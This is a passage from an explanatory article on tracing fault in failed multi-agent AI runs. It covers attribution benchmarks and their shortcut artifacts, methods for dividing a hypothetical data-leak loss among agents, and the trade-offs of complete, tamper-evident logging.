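A judge also does better when it has each agent's inputs. Who&When contains only the agents' outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failures that also includes each agent's inputs, settings and tool results. With these records and the correct answer to the task, the paper's standard method found the right step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% from the outputs alone. The 76% improvement reported in the paper is relative. Rerunning parts of the failed task to test a suspicion raised the result to 33%.

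In one of the three systems, the judge found only 8% of the errors in the first third of a run but 52% of those in the last third. Early mistakes, such as a poor division of the task, may not become visible until much later. An excessive grant may also be hard to find, because an orchestrator usually makes it near the start.

### Errors planted by researchers

Marking real failures by hand is slow, so researchers have also created failures artificially. *ReCast* (2026) describes the largest such collection, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its developers took successful runs, inserted one error in each and kept only those where the error made the task fail, so they knew the cause of each failure without asking experts.

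But planting an error can leave clues that identify it without any tracing of fault. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that judged each step without using the rest of the run. It found 95–100% of the errors in two of the collection's systems. In one of these, ALFAgent, the planting method also left no reasoning text after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

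Small models trained on the ALFAgent answers scored almost 100%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9. A company that chose its investigating software by benchmark score would therefore have picked the models whose scores dropped most when the logs changed.

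Xu and Gao also examined a dataset of 108 planted errors and 55 natural ones. A classifier that saw only the current turn found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error came largely from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a judge could explain a real leak.

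### One failure, several faulty steps

These accuracy figures depend on each failure having one correct culprit, but researchers define the culprit differently. Who&When assigns fault to the agent that made the earliest decisive error. TraceElephant assigns it to an agent that was supposed to catch the error and missed the last chance to do so. Suppose the employer had a checking agent that was supposed to block any file containing bank details, but it let the file through. The assistant would be at fault under the first rule and the checking agent under the second, even with the same log.

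Experts also disagree when they can mark as many steps as they like. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement may reflect how strict each specialist was. But a run can also contain many real mistakes. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another dataset in which people found 841 errors in 148 runs, nearly six per run.

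In and colleagues argue that low scores on single-culprit tests understate what models can do. When they compared the models' ranking of suspicious steps with the experts' ranking, all the models did better than chance. A ranking helps a developer decide what to check first, but it is less useful to a court, which has to decide whether a particular company contributed to the loss.

The failures in these datasets are also mostly wrong answers and unfinished tasks, so a judge that can find a bad web search may not be able to tell whether an agent exceeded its permissions or acted after a revocation.

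### Three ways to divide one loss

Even if investigators agree on every fact, they still need a way to weigh several failures. Suppose the 90,000-euro leak had two routes. The assistant shared every field in the invoices with the data agent and with a translation agent run by an outside company. Each should have removed the bank details before passing the invoices on, but neither did. As a result, two files with the details became public, and either would have been enough for the fraudsters.

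The loss could therefore happen only if the assistant's grant was too broad and at least one of the two later agents failed to narrow it, and in this case all three failed.

Courts commonly begin with the "but for" test, under which a failure counts as a cause if the loss would not have happened without it. The assistant's failure passes, because neither later agent would have had the bank details without its broad grant. If either later agent had removed the details, the other would still have leaked them, so only the assistant's failure counts as a cause. This seems too generous to the later agents, since each escapes blame only because the other also failed. Courts in many countries make exceptions for such cases.

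The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure instead. As *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating agent systems, summarises it, the degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before this failure made the difference. The assistant's failure already made the difference, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. For the data agent, one other fact would have to change. If the translation agent had removed the bank details, the loss would have depended on the data agent. So k is 1 and the degree is 1/2, and the same holds for the translation agent.

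The three degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the loss. Scaling them would give shares of 45,000, 22,500 and 22,500 euros, but nothing in the definition implies that a loss should be divided that way.

The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperation, does produce shares that add up to the total. It adds the failures one at a time, in every possible order, and charges the whole loss to the failure that completes the conditions for it:

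| First | Second | Third | Failure that completes the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Data agent | Translation agent | Data agent |
| Assistant | Translation agent | Data agent | Translation agent |
| Data agent | Assistant | Translation agent | Assistant |
| Data agent | Translation agent | Assistant | Assistant |
| Translation agent | Assistant | Data agent | Assistant |
| Translation agent | Data agent | Assistant | Assistant |

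Each order counts for a sixth of the loss, or 15,000 euros. The assistant completes the loss in four orders and each of the other two does so in one, so the assistant's share is 60,000 euros and the others' shares are 15,000 euros each.

The results differ because the methods measure different things. The "but for" test changes one fact and keeps the rest fixed. The degree of responsibility measures how far each failure was from being decisive. The Shapley value averages over situations in which some of the failures never happened, and its shares must add up to exactly 90,000 euros.

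None of these calculations is a rule of law for dividing damages. They treat all failures as equally careless, whereas a court could consider that the translation company had ignored a warning. Programs can't pay damages, so somebody has to convert the results into shares for companies, and the method affects the result. The employer runs both the assistant and the data agent, so adding up their Shapley values gives it 75,000 euros and leaves the translation company with 15,000. If the calculation instead treats each company as one party from the start, the employer bears all 90,000, because its failures are enough to cause the loss on their own and the translation company's failure is not.

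Software can calculate the degree of responsibility once it has a model of what depended on what. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system, uses a version of this calculation that also covers causes made up of several facts. Its planted test cases include a delegation chain in which one agent passed on an instruction faithfully, and two agents whose transcripts look the same although only one caused the harm. In one set of tests, the calculated degrees matched the planted answers exactly, but each additional suspect roughly doubled the computing time. If that trend continued, adding twenty suspects would make the calculation take about a million times as long.

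Someone investigating a real leak would first have to find out which steps depended on which earlier ones. *AUDITA*'s records therefore include the earlier messages an agent relied on and the exact version of the model, so that an investigator can rerun a step with one fact changed. According to *AUDITA*, standard agent logs leave these details out.

### What a complete log costs

A gap in the records can change the division of the loss. If the translation company produces no log, the investigator sees only two failures, both necessary, and the Shapley value assigns 45,000 euros each to the assistant and the data agent. The employer runs both, so it would appear to have caused the whole loss. The translation company therefore has a financial reason to keep its records incomplete.

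Cryptography helps only partly. A tamper-evident log links its entries so that any later change is visible. But as *HANSARD* points out, such a log can prove that nobody altered its entries, not that it includes every event. If the translation company's software never recorded the leak, its log would still pass every check.

Signed receipts would make omissions harder to hide. The employer's systems could withhold invoices until the translation agent signed for them, giving the employer its own proof of what arrived. The employer still wouldn't know what happened inside the translation company. *HANSARD* notes that defendants routinely cannot inspect the proprietary systems that produce evidence against them. An employer in a dispute with the translation company could face the same problem, unless its contract gave it a right to audit or a court ordered disclosure.

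The outside company may have legitimate reasons to refuse to share its full records. The extra records that raised accuracy in TraceElephant included prompts, agent settings and the design of the system. For a company that sells a translation agent, these may be its main trade secrets, and its logs may contain other customers' data. The two companies could name an independent examiner in advance, who would see the full records only after an incident and report only the relevant facts. The translation company could also give the examiner a hash of each day's log, which would make any later change detectable without disclosing the contents, but would not reveal events the company never logged.

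Full logs create their own privacy risk. A record of everything the agents received would contain another copy of the suppliers' leaked bank details. It would also capture what employees told their assistants, perhaps including remarks about their health or colleagues. European data-protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, but a claim may arrive years after the event.

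A company can reduce this conflict by handling full messages differently from the rest of the log. Grants, revocations, recipients and the names of the fields in each message take little space and contain few personal details. An entry stating that the data agent sent a field called `bank_account` to the charting company would be good evidence of the leak even without the account number. The company could encrypt the full messages, keep them for a shorter time and require two people to open them. Free text is harder to handle because bank details in the middle of a sentence have no field name to log, and the investigator often needs to know what one agent told another.
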